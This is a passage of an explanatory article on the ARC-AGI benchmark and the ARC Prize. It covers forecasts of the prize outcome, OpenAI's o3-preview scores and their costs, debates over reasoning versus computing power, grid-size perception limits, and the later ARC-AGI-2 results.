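Forecasters correctly expected the Grand Prize to go unclaimed, but they were very confident about the wrong winning score. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2024) drew 370 forecasts from 45 people on a public forecasting site. The final crowd forecast was:

| Winning score | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Below 40% | 0% |
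| 40% to below 55% (correct) | 2% |
| 55% to below 70% | 94% |
| 70% to below 85% | 3% |
| 85% or higher | 1% |

MindsAI's ineligibility probably explains the forecasters' miss, though this is an inference. MindsAI's 55.5% was just inside the favoured range, and the forecasters seem to have assumed that the leading team would win. The requirement to publish was known, so 94% was too high a probability for a forecast that depended on one team's willingness to share its code. The forecasters were also unlucky, since the ARChitects' 56.5% would have proved them right if the run had finished in time.

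### The prize after 2024

In December 2024, traders on the play-money site Manifold gave a 49% chance in the market *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* The market's terms kept the bar at 85% on the private set even if the organisers changed their requirements. The organisers kept the 85% threshold but replaced the puzzles with ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format. One commenter on the market thought this could be unfair to people who had spent months on the old puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) confirmed that the Grand Prize was still unclaimed after the second contest, so on the market's plain wording the answer was no.

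The 2025 contest attracted 1,455 teams, and the best score on the new private set was only 24.03%. The winning team, NVARC, built on the ARChitects' 2024 program and added a lot of synthetic data. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, and MindsAI, which published its code this time, came third with 12.64%.

The organisers made 2026 the last year for ARC-AGI-2. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the top eligible entry would receive the main award whatever its score, and there was a separate bonus for reaching 85%. Four teams passed 85% and shared a bonus of $150,000. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the results came out on 4 December and that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25%. All the winning programs are open source and run offline. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's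 award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

No open-source system has a published score of 85% on the original private set within the 2024 limits. The ARChitects' follow-up paper, *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025), reports a fairly close result on different tasks, solving 71.6% of the public evaluation set for about two cents per task. A program that solves 91% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles would probably also reach 85% on the original ones, but the contest has moved on and no longer offers a prize for showing it.

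## Did OpenAI's o3 pass the test, and what did its score show?

On 20 December 2024, forty days after the contest closed, OpenAI announced o3, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize had tested an experimental version, o3-preview, and presented the results at the announcement. With enough computing power, o3-preview solved 87.5% of the semi-private set, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. That exceeded the founders' 85% target, but on a different set of tasks from the one the prize required, and at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

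OpenAI chose two settings for the test. In one, o3-preview made 6 attempts, which ARC Prize calls samples, at each task. In the other, it made 1,024 attempts and used about 172 times as much computing.

| Set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million |
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion |
| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million |
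| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion |

The public scores are 7.1 and 4 points higher than the semi-private ones, within the organisers' 10-point limit for overfitting. With only 100 semi-private tasks, the standard error of the 87.5% is about 3 points, so a rerun on similar tasks could easily fall below 85%. At either setting, o3-preview scored far above the typical online worker's 60.2% on the public evaluation set, but well below the two people who had taken the private set.

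### Why OpenAI could not claim the prize

The contest was already over, and o3 could not have entered it anyway. As Melanie Mitchell explains in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, o3 ran only on OpenAI's servers, so it could not attempt the private set offline. OpenAI also kept the model closed, which the rules did not allow winners to do.

Cost alone would have ruled o3 out of the contest, which allowed about ten cents of computing per task. The run that passed 85% cost about $4,560 per task. ARC Prize promised to keep the competition going until someone produced an efficient open-source program that scored 85%.

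### What the runs cost

Nobody could buy access to o3 in December 2024, so ARC Prize estimated the cost from the prices of other OpenAI models. It has since revised the estimate twice. ARC Prize first put the smaller public run at $6,677, or about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive model, which raised the estimate tenfold. In December 2025 it switched to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens.

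One figure seems to have missed the last update. ARC Prize still lists the smaller public run at $66,772, but 111 million tokens at $80 per million cost only $8,880. The token counts give these approximate costs at each price:

| Price per million tokens | Semi-private, 6 samples | Public, 6 samples | Both 6-sample runs | Semi-private, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 (December 2024) | $2,000 | $6,700 | $8,700 | $340,000 |
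| $600 (March 2025) | $20,000 | $67,000 | $87,000 | $3.4 million |
| $80 (December 2025) | $2,680 | $8,880 | $11,560 | $456,000 |

To qualify for ARC-AGI-Pub, runs had to stay within a $10,000 limit that covered both sets together. The smaller runs were under the limit at the original price, and ARC Prize gave o3-preview first place with 75.7%, but they are slightly over it at the current price. ARC Prize still describes the 75.7% as within the budget, which is now true of each run separately but not of the two combined. The 1,024-sample runs are far over the limit at any of these prices. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task.

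### How two forecasting sites scored the result

The cost limit also led two forecasting sites to opposite answers. Metaculus resolved its question *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* to 20 December 2024, the day of the announcement. The median forecast had been July 2026, about a year and a half too late, but only four people had made forecasts, too few to show what informed people expected.

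Greenblatt's Manifold market, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, had a cost limit of roughly $10,000 and resolved NO for the end of 2024. o3's 91.5% run cost far more than the limit, and its cheaper run scored 82.8%, about nine tasks short of 85%.

### How o3-preview worked

OpenAI had revealed little about o3's design, so Chollet had to guess. In the ARC Prize report, he suggested that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought, the written steps of reasoning that lead to an answer, while a second model judges which ones look promising. He compared this to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that searches a tree of possible moves in chess or Go. Mitchell quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who thought the talk of tree search was "misguided" and that o3 could be a single language model writing out its reasoning.

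Statements from OpenAI's staff fit Lambert's guess better. *Beating ARC the hard way* (jbetker, 2024), whose writer worked at OpenAI but not on o3, describes o3 proposing a solution, testing it in its own written reasoning and trying again until one works. The forum post *o3*, which collects material from the announcement, quotes the explanation that o3 "is powered by further scaling up RL beyond o1". RL is reinforcement learning, and o1 was OpenAI's previous reasoning model. Neither description mentions a separate search program or rules one out.

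Mitchell understands the samples as independent attempts at the same prompt, with the most common answer chosen. The token counts partly support this. On the semi-private set, o3-preview used about 56,000 tokens per sample at both settings, as expected if the larger run repeated the same process more times. But on the public set, the average fell from about 46,000 tokens to 23,000 in the larger run, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why.

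If Mitchell is right, the extra samples help when the correct answer is uncommon but still more common than any single wrong one. Suppose o3-preview finds the correct grid in 20% of its attempts, and no wrong grid turns up in more than 5%. In six attempts, the correct grid appears at least twice only about a third of the time, so the vote is often close to random. In 1,024 attempts, it appears about 205 times, and no wrong grid appears more than about 51 times. Voting can't select the correct answer when several wrong ones are more common, but Greenblatt's method could, because it discarded any program that failed the demonstration pairs.

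### Training on the public puzzles

ARC Prize labelled the tested model "tuned" because OpenAI had trained it on 300 tasks, or 75% of the public training set. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how much it had helped.

The forum post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(* argues that the public training examples probably accounted for most of the score, since OpenAI would otherwise have published a result without them. Commenters replied that the public training set exists for training, and the post's author apologised for the word "cheated". OpenAI staff denied fine-tuning o3 for the test and described the puzzles as a tiny part of the model's general training data.

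The contest's rules allowed training on ARC-like examples, so the accusation that o3 cheated is wrong. The ARChitects trained on over a thousand times as many such examples as o3 did. The post's point about the comparison with other commercial models is stronger. OpenAI had not announced any such training for GPT-4o, so some of the rise from GPT-4o's 5% to o3's 75.7% may come from practice with the format.

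### A breakthrough, or a great deal of computing?

Chollet called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that brute force alone could not explain its scores. He thought o3 could combine stored programs into a new program for each task. On the podcast, he had said that language models could not do this. He did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks, but Fortune (2024) quotes him calling it "a big milestone on the way towards AGI".

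He also denied that the result vindicated scale. "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results," he wrote, concluding that further progress would depend on new ideas. Others saw the result as a success for a different kind of scaling, training a language model with more and more reinforcement learning (RL). Among them, the OpenAI employee jbetker wrote that "using RL to learn reasoning continues to scale". Lambert, in *OpenAI's o3* (2024), called the model a step change as influential as GPT-4.

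The best argument for this view is that o3 improved at many other things at the same time. Zvi Mowshowitz's round-up *o3 oh my* reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 25%. Training on 300 grid puzzles can't explain that. OpenAI also did little to adapt the model to ARC. According to Mitchell, the prompt was very simple, and o3-preview received each grid as rows of digits.

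Chollet is right that making GPT-4 bigger would probably not have been enough. But the result counts against his earlier view that progress required combining neural networks with program search. As he describes it, o3-preview is close to the counterexample that one of Greenblatt's commenters had proposed, a language model that solves the puzzles without running any code. He still counts it as program search because he considers a chain of thought to be a program in ordinary language, but he concedes that o3 can't run such a program to check it. If any written reasoning counts as a program, it is hard to see what a language model could do to prove him wrong.

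The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich called the score "a very impressive leap in performance". But in *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning* he says that nobody can judge the score's significance without knowing how o3 works, and that an open-source replication would be needed. Faisal reports that open-source programs passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, which partly addresses Dietterich's concern, although these programs are not copies of o3.

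Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, object more broadly that o3 succeeded by trying huge numbers of combinations of operations, and that this method cannot lead to AGI. They argue that trial and error is unusually effective on ARC puzzles because every rule combines operations from a small fixed stock, and the demonstration pairs let a solver test a rule before answering. Most real problems, they say, have neither feature. For example, a traveller must decide that price matters before comparing routes by price, and often can't try a solution out in advance.

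Their argument about the benchmark is persuasive, because brute-force programs had already solved much of the private set in 2020. Their claim about o3 is much less convincing. o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per task, while Greenblatt's program used about 2,000 to score 43%. Each of o3's attempts was very long and may have included many failed ideas, but a person working on a hard puzzle can also take a long time and try many ideas that fail.

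Mitchell at first described o3's method as brute force, then withdrew the term because the model chooses intelligently what to try. She mainly doubted whether o3 had grasped the ideas behind the puzzles. She cited a neural network that played the video game Breakout very well until researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels, which suggested that the network had never learned what a paddle was.

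She and her colleagues, including Beger and Fu, later looked for similar shortcuts in o3. *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities* reports their tests on ConceptARC, whose simple tasks each focus on one idea, such as top versus bottom. In one example, o3 produced the correct grid, but the rule it gave ignored top and bottom and did not fit two of the demonstrations. A correct grid therefore does not prove that the model found the intended rule. The contest's scores have the same weakness because they count only the final grid.

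### Large grids

Some of o3-preview's failures seem to have little to do with reasoning. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, AI researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar sorted the public evaluation tasks by the total number of cells in their demonstration grids. He reports that models before o3 did well on small tasks but struggled above about 512 cells, while the limit for o3-preview was perhaps 4,096. People's success rates, which he took from LeGris and colleagues, did not depend on grid size. The average person did worse than o3-preview on small tasks but better on the largest ones.

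He blames the text format. A language model reads a grid as one long line of digits, so two cells that touch vertically can be 60 tokens apart. It may also have to write up to 1,800 tokens without an error. In several failures, o3-preview's answers clearly reflected the right idea but skipped a row or had the wrong grid size.

To test the explanation, Bober-Irizar doubled every row and column in 39 tasks that o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, had solved on the first try. This quadrupled the number of cells but left the rule much the same. The model solved only 8 of the enlarged tasks. Chance can't explain a drop that large, because o1-mini could repeat about two-thirds of its earlier successes (39 of 57) when the tasks were unchanged.

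Most ARC tasks have around 1,024 cells, between the old limit and the new one. A model that crosses that range solves many more tasks, even if its reasoning has improved only moderately. Bober-Irizar therefore thinks that ARC understated the reasoning of earlier models and may have exaggerated o3's advance. This also weakens Chollet's reply to Patel that reading the grid could not be the main difficulty, because the small variations he mentioned would not have exposed a problem with size.

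### Later models

The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 scored much lower than the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% on the semi-private set at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, o3 returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but the tasks it finished first were probably the easier ones.

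OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model. It had less computing power available, and OpenAI had adapted it for chat and other products and had not trained it directly on ARC. Any of these changes could have lowered the score, so the drop doesn't show how much the preview's 300 training tasks had raised its score.

The released o3 scored 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at its low setting and 2.9% at medium. Chollet had predicted in December that o3 might score below 30% on the new puzzles even with heavy computing. People could still solve them, partly because Chollet and colleagues kept only tasks that at least two untrained testers had solved.

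Scores on the new puzzles rose quickly. By December 2025, according to ARC Prize (2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on them at $2.20 per task, whereas o3 had scored 2.9% at $2.52. The start-up Poetiq reached 54%, at about $30 per task, with a program that made Google's Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

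These scores suggest that o3-preview's result was not a one-off that depended on heavy spending. They are weaker evidence that models can reason about unfamiliar puzzles, because the format is now familiar to them. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, the prompt didn't mention ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. It could not tell whether companies had trained on this material deliberately, or how much it had raised their scores.
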